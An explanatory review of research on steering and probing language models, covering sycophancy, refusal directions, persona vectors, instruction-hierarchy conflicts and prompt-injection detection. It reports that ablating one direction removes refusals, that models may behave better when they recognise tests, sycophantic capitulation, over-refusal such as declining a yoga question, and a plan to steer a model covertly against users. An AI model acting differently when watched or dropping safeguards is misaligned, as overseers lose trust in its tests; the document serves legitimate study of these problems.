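Panickssery and colleagues' figures show inconsistent steering for sycophancy, although they write that the vectors steered all seven behaviours consistently. Both adding and subtracting the vector lowered the multiple-choice score, and this happened in the 13B model too. Open-ended answers moved in the intended direction, but by less than a point on the ten-point scale. At twice the strength, the effect was easy to see. The model called eating only dessert for every meal "a great idea" with the vector added, and recommended a balanced diet with it subtracted.

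Multiple-choice and open-ended tests give different results for other behaviours too. The refusal vector had a large effect on the choice between two given answers but none on the average rating of free text. Adding the myopic reward vector did not change the multiple-choice score but had the largest open-ended effect in the table. A vector that changes which letter a model picks may therefore have little effect on its ordinary answers, and the reverse also happens. All of these averages come from only 50 questions per behaviour.

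The label "survival instinct" is misleading. The researchers told GPT-4 to give high scores to answers that accept being switched off, and in the paper's example, adding the vector makes the model tell the user to "feel free to unplug me". Subtracting the vector to make a model more compliant would therefore make it less compliant.

Panickssery and colleagues also claim that steering generalises better than fine-tuning, because steering raised the sycophancy score in free text, while a model fine-tuned to pick sycophantic answers scored 0. But the fine-tuned model picked the sycophantic option on only 44% of held-out multiple-choice questions, so it hadn't learned the behaviour. For five of the other six behaviours, fine-tuning increased the free-text score more than steering did.

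Subtracting the sycophancy vector made the models slightly more truthful, raising the TruthfulQA score by 0.02 on the 13B model and 0.01 on the 7B model. Adding it lowered the scores by 0.03 and 0.05, respectively.

Later work questions whether sycophancy is a single trait. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, such as "You are fantastic", which can accompany a right or a wrong answer. It also treats agreement with a true claim as a separate behaviour. This distinction matters for steering because reducing sycophantic agreement should not make a model contradict users who are right.

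*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tests for this problem. The tested model agreed with false claims 93% of the time when the user wrote casually, but only 5% of the time under a neutral framing and 2% under an expert one. The sycophancy direction extracted from the casual prompts turned out to represent agreement in general. Steering against it reduced agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 3% under the casual framing and by 30% under the neutral framing, where the model had rarely been sycophantic to begin with.

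Zou and colleagues trained adapters to steer Llama 2 Chat away from two broader tendencies, power-seeking and immoral behaviour, in 30 text games. The 7B model's power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while its game reward stayed almost the same. The 13B model changed by similar amounts. These reductions are modest, although the games are closer to real use than multiple-choice questions.

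### Refusal

The strongest result for a single direction concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction on which refusal depends. Intervening on it can make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, or refuse requests it would normally answer. After one such intervention, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

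The models came from five families, and their developers had used different kinds of safety training. They all ended up with such a simple structure, which suggests that refusal is a fairly thin layer on top of what a model can do. Arditi and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call the current safety fine-tuning of open models brittle.

Their experiments show that one direction is enough to control refusal, which leaves open whether others would work as well. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for whole regions of activation space with this property. The regions are cones, which consist of all the vectors

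v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the vectors bᵢ are perpendicular to one another. In a two-dimensional cone, for example, two perpendicular directions both control refusal, and so does every direction between them. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. This is unlike the days of the week, where the points between two meaningful activations seem to mean little. The original direction still works, but it is one of many.

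The direction could represent recognition that a request is harmful, or the refusal itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives evidence that these are separate steps. On Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, though the harmfulness direction did so much less often on Llama 2 and Qwen2. The researchers then designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects if they represent different things, and the effects were opposite.

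*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends this to newer models that reason before answering. In GPT-OSS, the two directions were again almost perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.16. But the four models tested differed in what their refusals relied on, so an explanation of refusal that holds for one model may not hold for another. Refusal followed perceived harm in OLMo and GPT-OSS, though only OLMo had causal evidence for this. A third model's refusals responded to moral content more broadly, and it was unclear what the fourth model's refusals relied on.

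Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for instance because a request is too vague or beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and reports a different direction for each. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests. Yet steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. An analysis with sparse autoencoders may explain why. It found that the categories share a core of refusal features, while additional features for each category affect how the model words its refusal. This fits the earlier findings reasonably well, since a single vector can control whether a model refuses by acting on the shared core, and probes can still tell the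 categories apart.

Refusal directions also transfer between languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports similar directions across languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. However, harmful and harmless requests were easiest to separate in English. The models may therefore refuse less reliably in other languages because they distinguish harmful requests less clearly there, even though the refusal direction is similar.

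### Persona vectors

The vectors described so far all required someone to design suitable pairs of prompts. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which largely automate this work. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from only a plain-language description of a character trait. The vector is a difference in means. Subtracting it during generation can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

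Persona vectors have two uses besides ordinary steering. The first is monitoring. A developer can track how far a model's activations lie along the vector and notice a growing trait without reading every answer. The second is preventive steering, in which the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the training data puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

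*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) independently tests persona steering on Llama and Qwen models. Fine-tuning on data that showed a trait such as sycophancy or hallucination raised expression of that trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the text coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. Steering during generation reduced trait expression to below 6% and kept coherence above 89%, except for hallucination on Llama, where coherence fell to 40% at the highest steering strength.

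The two sets of results can't be compared directly, although they seem to favour steering during generation. The researchers applied that method to the original models, which showed little of the trait, so the task was far easier than for preventive steering. Each result also comes from a single run.

The audit mainly tested whether persona vectors also affect safety, and they seem to overlap with refusal to some extent. This overlap made the models safer in most runs, but not when Llama was steered against sycophancy. A developer who tests only the target trait could miss a change in safety. Zou and colleagues saw a similar connection in 2023, when an emotion vector changed whether Llama 2 13B Chat refused harmful requests.

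*PERSONA* (2026) tries to cover personality more systematically. It uses ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality trait, such as extraversion. Trait expression rose steadily with steering strength, then levelled off. Scores from three judge models, each from a different organisation, showed this pattern, so it isn't specific to one judge, although all three are language models.

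*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) divides traits into those that two open-weight models show by default, those that steering can bring out, and those for which the usual method finds no working vector. Failure to find a vector didn't always mean that the trait had no direction, because a vector from a related fine-tuned model could still work. When the researchers combined vectors for two traits, the vectors interfered destructively only if both traits needed steering to appear. The researchers conclude that persona vectors are more useful for understanding how training has changed a model than for adjusting its traits.

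At least some of these directions predate the training that turns a model into an assistant. Panickssery and colleagues extracted vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B and found that they had a significant effect on the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows persona vectors through pretraining and reports that they stay informative in later stages of training. Instruction vectors similarly carry over between the base and tuned versions of Gemma. Post-training may therefore mostly change how strongly a model expresses traits it could already represent.

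### Steering in developers' tests

Developers also steer models to test them before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which makes a good result hard to trust. To check for this, testers can suppress the activations that represent being tested and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

A section of Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the use of this method in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer simulated conversations. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the model became more aware of evaluations during post-training, and that sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations became active more often. Anthropic's researchers steered along those features.

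Anthropic again used interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" in automated audits, according to the system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model cooperated more with harmful system prompts and attempts at misuse, while the effects on other evaluations were limited.

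Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, in which case the ordinary test results are too favourable. Alternatively, asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so suppressing the thought removes a safeguard that would also have worked in real use. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which is right. Steering could also have changed the behaviour by disturbing the model, as random directions did in Heo and colleagues' experiment. Ruling this out requires comparing the results with those from unrelated vectors of the same size. Mowshowitz adds that steering made the model mention being tested less often but, in some conditions, had little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested.

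In June 2026, Anthropic also planned to use steering on a released model. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter users' queries and steer the model, without telling the user, so that it wouldn't help develop rival frontier models. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, and Fable 5 now visibly hands such requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, dated 9 June, has a changelog entry from 11 June that refers to an "initial version" of these safeguards. The objection to the original plan doesn't depend on how well steering works, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell deliberate steering from an ordinary mistake.

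## Can steering decide whose instruction wins?

Steering towards a format or a trait changes what a model does, regardless of who asked for it. Many applications need more specific control, because instructions can come from the company that deploys the model, the person who uses it and the documents it reads, and these instructions sometimes conflict. The usual rule is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as web search. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow a ranking of this kind, but many open models often break it. Steering could help if it specifically strengthened the system prompt's authority.

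Conflicting format instructions make a clean test because no answer can satisfy both, and a short program can check which one the model followed. The requests are harmless, so refusal training should matter little. Researchers can also swap the two instructions to cancel out a model's preference for one of the formats.

### Borrowing authority from social cues

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 120,000 prompts, each with two incompatible instructions about language, length or keywords. In some prompts, one instruction was in the system message and the other in the user's message. The rest put both in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different social standing, such as a CEO and an intern, a *Nature* paper and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority.

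Linear probes at the last prompt token predicted whether the model would obey the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither. AUROC was above 0.89 for every kind of conflict, but it was computed by pooling the three outcomes, so a high score is easy to reach. If a model obeyed the user in 80% of conflicts, the system prompt in 15% and neither in 5%, a classifier that assigned those probabilities to every prompt would score about 0.88 without using any activations.

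The probes for the three social conflicts were similar to one another, but the probe for system–user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to them. Zeng concludes that the model represents the two kinds of conflict in distinct subspaces. The layout of the prompts may also contribute to the difference, since only the system–user prompts split the instructions between two messages.

Llama obeyed a majority far more readily than a system prompt, so Zeng tried to transfer that obedience with

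v = average activation for majority–minority conflicts − average activation for system–user conflicts.

The test question was "What is the capital of China?", with the system prompt and user message giving conflicting instructions: one asked for fewer than five words and the other for more than 30. Adding v at layer 12 shortened the answer whichever of them had asked for brevity. Zeng interprets the vector as strengthening instruction following regardless of role. But the answers only ever got shorter, which is also what a vector for brevity would produce. A random vector of equal norm also shortened the answers in one of the two arrangements. One test question isn't enough to determine what the vector represents, but adding it clearly did not restore the system prompt's priority.

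### Which models respect the system prompt?

For *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues built a benchmark of 41 conflicts between instructions, such as JSON against plain English, bulleted against numbered lists, and English against Spanish. They tested each conflict on 50 tasks, swapped the two sides, and used five wordings for each side. With controls, this gave 114,800 prompts per model. All eight models followed an instruction more than 94% of the time when the prompt contained no conflicting one, but in a conflict they followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time. The difficulty of the instructions therefore can't explain that range.

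A low rate could mean that a model disregards system messages or that it prefers the later of any two instructions. To tell these apart, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message. Their System Authority Delta is the share of conflicts an instruction wins in the system message minus the share it wins when it comes first in the user's message.

| Model | System Authority Delta | Answers that comment on the conflict |
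|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the top three models hierarchy-respecting and the bottom three anti-hierarchy. The system channel makes almost no difference to the two in between. Gemma-3-27B's chat format has no separate system role and adds the system text to the user's message, which probably explains its score near zero. It also pointed out the contradiction more often than any other model, so pointing out a conflict does not guarantee resolving it correctly. Telling gpt-oss-20b that its system-level configuration was "locked" and took priority raised its compliance by 27 percentage points, but the same wording had almost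 no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Predicting the winner

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose it for probing and steering because an intervention would have to overcome a strong tendency to side with the user. They balanced the data so that each side won half the time, then trained three kinds of probe on activations at the last prompt token. The difference in means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, where 0.5 is guessing), and logistic regression reached 0.92. The best probe, at 0.97, had the direction

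θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations when the system and the user win, and Σ describes how activations vary within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to small but consistent differences than to large, erratic ones. Although all three probes worked, their directions had little in common. The difference in means and the best probe had an average cosine similarity of just 0.02.

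The metadata baseline scored 0.80 using only the type of conflict, the wording style on each side and which instruction was in the system prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues treat the 17-point gap as information beyond these surface facts, but some of it may still come from them, because the baseline gives each fact a separate weight and so misses combinations that activations can contain. For example, if a model always answers in plain English when either instruction calls for it, the system prompt wins exactly when it contains that instruction. Predicting this requires combining the type of conflict with the order of the instructions.

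The researchers found similar scores for Qwen2.5-7B (0.951, against a baseline of 0.750) and gpt-oss-20b (0.930, against 0.770). These scores are weaker evidence that the probes predict the outcome, because the best score for gpt-oss came from the first token of the answer and the best for Qwen from the last, when the outcome was already in the text. The probes also depended on the category of conflict. Average accuracy was only 0.68 on Qwen and 0.65 on gpt-oss within one category, and it fell to 0.50 and 0.56 across categories. Heo and colleagues' compliance probes similarly failed on new types of instruction.

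### Steering Llama towards the system prompt

The steering experiment used four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". The researchers ran each conflict both ways round, which gave eight cells of 96 answers. They trained one logistic-regression probe per conflict at layer 12, averaged the four directions and scaled the result to length 1. They counted only answers that passed a rule-based check for repetition and similar faults. Without this check, one setting appeared to give 27.6% compliance, even though 98.3% of its output was repetition loops.

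Without steering, 13.2% of the usable answers followed the system prompt. Adding the average direction raised this to 39.5% at a strength of 5 and 53.0% at a strength of 7. Clamping the activations to a matching target gave nearly the same result, 52.2%. Each of the four probe directions did much worse alone, at 11% to 26% with a strength of 5. The direction that best separated the outcomes on these four conflicts reached 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition, so probe accuracy poorly predicted how well a direction would steer.

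At the peak, six of the eight cells were above 0.65 and the other two stayed at the floor. In one of those two, the system prompt demanded JSON and the user plain English. With the roles reversed, compliance was 0.85. A vector that pushed the model towards plain English, whoever asked for it, would produce the same pattern. The tense conflict was just as one-sided, with compliance at 0.95 in one arrangement and at the floor in the other. The list and greeting conflicts are better evidence that steering can decide whose instruction wins, because compliance rose in both arrangements, which a push towards one particular format can't explain.

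Steering also damaged some answers, which the overall figure of 0.530 doesn't show. The average would be at least 0.59 if every cell had contributed the same number of usable answers, so the check for faults must have removed more answers from the cells where steering worked. Some answers that passed the check were also poor. When told to begin with "Hello", the steered model wrote "Hello, I can't engage in conversation" before briefly explaining photosynthesis. In another answer, the model avoided the past tense by switching to the future, which the checking program counted as present, and told a user who wanted to save money that they would "not be able to find any practical ways" to do so.

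Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered only Llama-3.1-8B, and only on the four conflicts they had used to derive the directions. They have not shown that the vector works on the other 37, let alone on conflicts about meaning or safety.

### Authority or position?

A system prompt outranks a user's message, but it also comes first, has its own role in the chat format, and often reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these properties separately while keeping the instructions the same. They collected 1.89 million answers from 14 models in the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, and used programs to check which instruction each answer followed. They studied only behaviour, without probes or steering.

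When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first won 72% to 95% of the time, counting only answers that followed one of them. In separate messages, the first won only 23% to 63% of the time. This complicates the System Authority Delta, which compares instructions in separate messages with instructions in a single message. Moving the first instruction into a system message also separates it from the conflicting one, and that alone may make it win much less often. The negative scores for Qwen2.5 and Llama therefore don't necessarily mean that those models discount the system role. Laddha and colleagues did not test these two model families, but the effect appeared in every model they tested.

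An instruction from the operator at the start of the system message won 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines on Qwen 3, 12% to 42% on Qwen 3.5, and 63% and 76% on the two gpt-oss models. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the same labelled text won less often in the real system message than at the start of a user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points in every model and reasoning setting. The chat formats also put the descriptions of available tools in the system message, so being near those descriptions could cause the disadvantage. None of the models showed it in format tasks, which have no such tools.

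These results suggest also testing the steering vector on the control prompts, where both instructions are in the user's message. In all of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering prompts, the system instruction came before the user's, so a vector that strengthened whichever instruction came first would have looked like one that strengthened the system's authority. If steering strengthened the first instruction just as much in the control prompts, the vector would have little to do with the system role.

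### Changing how much each instruction counts

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents V-Steer, a method that changes how much the privileged instruction and the conflicting one each contribute to the attention steps. Someone must first mark which tokens belong to each instruction, but the method doesn't need an authority direction.

An attention head forms its output as a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token it can attend to. V-Steer multiplies these vectors by fixed factors:

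output = Σ_t a_t (m_t v_t),

where a_t is the head's attention to token t and v_t is that token's value vector. By default, m_t is 3.5 for the system's instruction, 0.25 for the user's conflicting instruction and 1 for everything else. For example, if a head gives the system's instruction a total weight of 0.2 and the user's a weight of 0.6, the effective weights become 0.7 and 0.15.

The method edits only the heads through which the user's instruction, which should lose, contributes more than the other instruction to the first token of the answer. To find them, it processes the prompt, takes the most likely first token, and calculates how much each instruction contributes to that token's score through each head. Because models store value vectors for reuse, a single edit lasts for the whole answer and adds only about 1% to the time per token.

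On a benchmark of system–user conflicts, V-Steer raised compliance with the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.2% to 83.2% on Llama-3.1-70B. Across all settings, rates rose from below 18% to between 70% and 92%. Appending "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message never brought compliance above 32%.

The researchers also used IHEval, a broader benchmark with conflicts between system prompts, user messages, earlier conversation and tool output. The last column in the table shows models that other researchers trained specifically to respect the hierarchy.

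| Model | Unsteered | Hierarchy explained in prompt | V-Steer | V-Steer and prompt | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 25.4 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 40.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 65.2 |

V-Steer did best on conflicts over rules such as format, where it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 17.8 to 70.8. On safety conflicts it reached 39.1, or 54.2 with the added prompt, while the best of the trained versions scored 85.5.

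V-Steer can also lower scores when instructions don't conflict. When the system and user agreed, it lowered Llama's average score by only 2.0 points, but the two safety scores fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. A simpler version boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, including the task. This reduced Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6. With weaker suppression, the MMLU score was 64.2, and compliance in conflicts still rose from 6.8% to 60.6%.

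These results show that steering can decide whose instruction wins, at least when someone has already identified the two sides. V-Steer does not detect which side has authority, so it can favour either one. Zeng and colleagues reversed the factors to favour the intern in conflicts between a CEO and an intern, and Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the CEO fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

### Instructions and data

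When a model reads tool output, it often has to recognise that a sentence is not an instruction for it. If a user wants a summary of a web page that contains the words "answer in French", the model should treat those words as part of the page. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measured this by putting the task in the system prompt and putting data that contained a stray instruction in the user's message. Separation scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3 to 73.2% for Gemma 2B, and larger models did not reliably score higher.

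Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, tried to detect when a text changes what the model takes its task to be. They recorded the activation at the last token before and after the model read an outside text, and trained a linear classifier on the difference:

d = h(user's task + outside text) − h(user's task).

The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.99 on six models, even for kinds of inserted instruction absent from the training data. Its signal depended on how the model was likely to interpret the text. Questions phrased as direct commands triggered the probe more than the same questions occurring naturally in a passage, and prompting the model to ignore instructions in the text weakened the signal.

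High scores on such tests can simply reflect text length, because inserting an instruction makes a text longer. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also processes images, as it worked through recorded browsing tasks. The probes scored 0.705 for instructions hidden in a page's text and 0.771 for those hidden in a tool's output. A baseline using only four numbers, including the change in prompt length, scored a perfect 1.000. This shows that the test could be solved without understanding the text, although the baseline would not work as a detector in real use because the change in length is known only when researchers have both versions of a page. Abdelnabi and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by including longer documents in their test data.

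Probes can also classify individual tokens. *ASIDE* (2025) reports that ordinary models need several layers before a linear probe can reliably distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. In a model that embeds the two differently, the probe was 100% accurate from the start.

In ordinary models, the apparent role of a text depends heavily on its style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped each passage of web text in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn, and trained linear probes to identify the tag from each token's activation. The probes couldn't use a passage's content, since it was the same under every tag. The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations in four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, the probes still assigned the text a 76% to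 88% probability of being from a user, and at most 20% of being from a tool.

The later a token came, the less its activation resembled that of system text, and inserting system tags made no difference. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell suggest that this is why long system prompts lose priority.

Role probe scores are also related to whether a model follows an instruction. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted probe, which measured how much text resembled a system message, on documents with embedded instructions. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, AUROC against ordinary documents was 0.822 for instructions that the model followed and 0.631 for those it ignored. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the scores were 0.802 and 0.757. A probe trained only to detect the presence of an embedded instruction showed the opposite pattern on Qwen, with 0.637 for followed and 0.898 for ignored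 instructions. Detecting an instruction and giving it authority may therefore produce different activations. However, the followed and ignored instructions were different texts, so their wording could account for part of the difference.

The tags themselves are easy to detect. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained probes to identify the source of a text in four open models, with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. But accuracy was already near its maximum at layer 0, before any real processing, and fell to chance when Leong removed the tags. The probes had probably learned the chat format rather than an abstract idea of where text comes from. Leong also steered seven open models along source directions, but this didn't change whether a model mentioned a file-deletion tool in any of 1,895 trials. This measure is crude. A model can mention the tool while refusing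 to use it, so a change from refusing to complying could have gone unnoticed.

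## Why do accurate probe directions often steer badly?

In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment on conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the two outcomes steered far worse than an average of four other directions. Researchers have found similar gaps between probe accuracy and steering performance in tool use, medical questions, gambling and robots. No single explanation covers all of these cases.

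### Decodable, robustly decodable, steerable

When researchers write that a model "represents" a property, they may mean different things. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) defines three such claims. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on new data of the same kind as the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, is still correct after someone alters the input to change the property. It is steerable if moving an activation along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would have on the altered input.

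A probe for the JSON instruction that only detected the word "JSON" would pass the test for weak decodability but fail the test for strong decodability on a prompt such as "Explain in plain prose what JSON is". Even a probe that passed both tests might be useless for steering.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied these tests to π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They trained probes to predict task progress, measured as the share of the task's time that remains. A linear probe at layer 0 reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They then changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" without changing the images. The arm had made no progress on the new task, yet the probe's output barely changed. The probe had probably learned to estimate progress from the images alone.

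A new probe at layer 10, trained on data that included swapped instructions, did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33.

For the steering test, they used

h' = h + (Δ / ‖w‖²) w,

where w is the list of probe weights and Δ is the desired change in the probe's output. The formula changes that output by exactly Δ, because w · w = ‖w‖². The researchers tried to make the task appear 20% further along. Probes at later layers registered no change, and the arm's movements did not match those from a later stage of the task.

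Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that task progress is strongly decodable but not steerable, though these two results come from different probes. They steered along the layer-0 direction, which had failed the instruction swap, rather than the layer-10 direction, which had passed it.

### The geometry of separating and moving

The steering formula ensures that the probe's output changes as intended, but the rest of the activation may hardly change. For example, suppose activations have two entries that vary independently. On average, activations with an instruction exceed those without it by (3, 0.3). Within each group, the entries have variances of 9 and 0.01, so their standard deviations are 3 and 0.1.

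In the first entry, the gap between the groups is only as large as one standard deviation, so the groups overlap heavily. The gap in the second entry is ten times smaller, but it equals three standard deviations. A good classifier therefore relies mostly on the second entry. The best linear classifier has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = (3/9, 0.3/0.01) = (0.33, 30).

The table compares its direction with the difference in means, assuming normally distributed groups of equal size.

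| Direction | Unit vector | Gap in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | (0.01, 1.00) | 3.16 | 94% |
| Difference in means | (0.995, 0.10) | 1.01 | 69% |

The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.11, so they are almost perpendicular.

Now suppose a researcher wants to turn activations without the instruction into activations with it. Adding the difference in means moves the average of one group exactly onto the average of the other. A step of about (0.004, 0.33) along the classifier's direction changes the classifier's output as much as adding the difference in means does, but it leaves the first entry, which contains most of the difference between the groups, almost unchanged. Making the step as long as the difference in means doesn't solve the problem, because it adds about (0.03, 3.01), which covers only 1% of the gap in the first entry and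 moves the second entry by 30 standard deviations.

Whether this matters depends on which entries the later layers use. If they used only the second entry, a short step along the classifier's direction would work well. When nobody knows which entries they use, the difference in means is a safer choice because it shifts every entry to the right average, although it also adds irrelevant differences.

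Real activations have thousands of entries, so a probe has many more chances to find small but consistent differences. As in the example, Balp-Straffon and colleagues' best probe was almost perpendicular to the difference in means.

### Steering tool use

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) compared several directions under the same conditions. Five open models solved problems in steps, each beginning with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". Models often use tools when they don't need them, so the researchers looked for a vector that would discourage this. They ran example solutions through each model, recorded the activation at the marker before each heading, and subtracted the average activation for code steps from the average for reasoning steps.

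Adding this vector at the markers reduced Llama-3.1-8B's tool use on maths questions from 1.93 to 0.35 calls per question, while accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.3%. Removing the vector's direction raised tool use to 2.25 calls per question.

The researchers tested five directions at layer 45 of Llama-3.1-70B, all scaled to the same length, on 200 maths questions. One was a "whitened" difference in means, which rescales each entry according to how much it varies, and two others were controls. In the table, AUROC measures how well each direction separates code steps from reasoning steps.

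| Direction | AUROC | Tool calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.945 | 0.235 | 69.5% |
| Whitened difference in means | 0.961 | 0.405 | 69.0% |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5% |
| Random direction | 0.614 | 1.680 | 74.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 73.5% |

The linear probe separated the steps perfectly, but it reduced tool use much less than the difference in means did. Compared with a random direction, the probe reduced tool use by about a quarter and the difference in means by 86%. Chen and colleagues give no unsteered figure for this comparison, so the random direction is a fairer baseline than the 3.53 calls per question that the unsteered model made in their main experiment. The two set-ups must differ, because the difference in means lowered tool use only to 0.82 calls per question in the main experiment.

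The whitened vector's results support the geometric explanation. Like the best classifier in the example, this vector gives more weight to entries that vary little. It separated the steps slightly better than the ordinary difference in means but steered slightly worse. This is only one comparison, on one model and one pair of headings.

A vector that just stopped the model from writing the word "Code" could produce the same results. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B name its actions in JSON, where that heading never appears. The original vector still removed 63.9% of tool calls. But a vector extracted from the JSON version removed only 15.5% of calls in the original format, so the effect depends partly on how the model writes its steps.

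On the 70B model, activations at tool steps were almost perpendicular to the difference in means, and Chen and colleagues consider it an open question why steering works anyway. The AUROC of 0.945 makes this less puzzling. Cosine similarity compares the vector with the whole activation, most of which has nothing to do with tools, so it can be near zero even when the two kinds of step reliably have different projections onto the vector.

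### Can probe accuracy predict control?

Accuracy may still be informative for comparing the same type of direction across models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The study asked eight Qwen and Llama models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) trivia questions and followed each answer with pushback such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?".

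For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it gave in, comparing only cases with the same question. They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions. All three models with 7 billion or more parameters reached this level, and none of the smaller ones did. A direction for whether the prompt contained any pushback had an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. As with format instructions, detecting the request was much easier than predicting the model's response.

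Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the capitulation direction at every layer in three of the models and measured how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUROC | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

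Only the most accurate of the three directions had a clear effect, lowering the rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts whether a direction influences behaviour.

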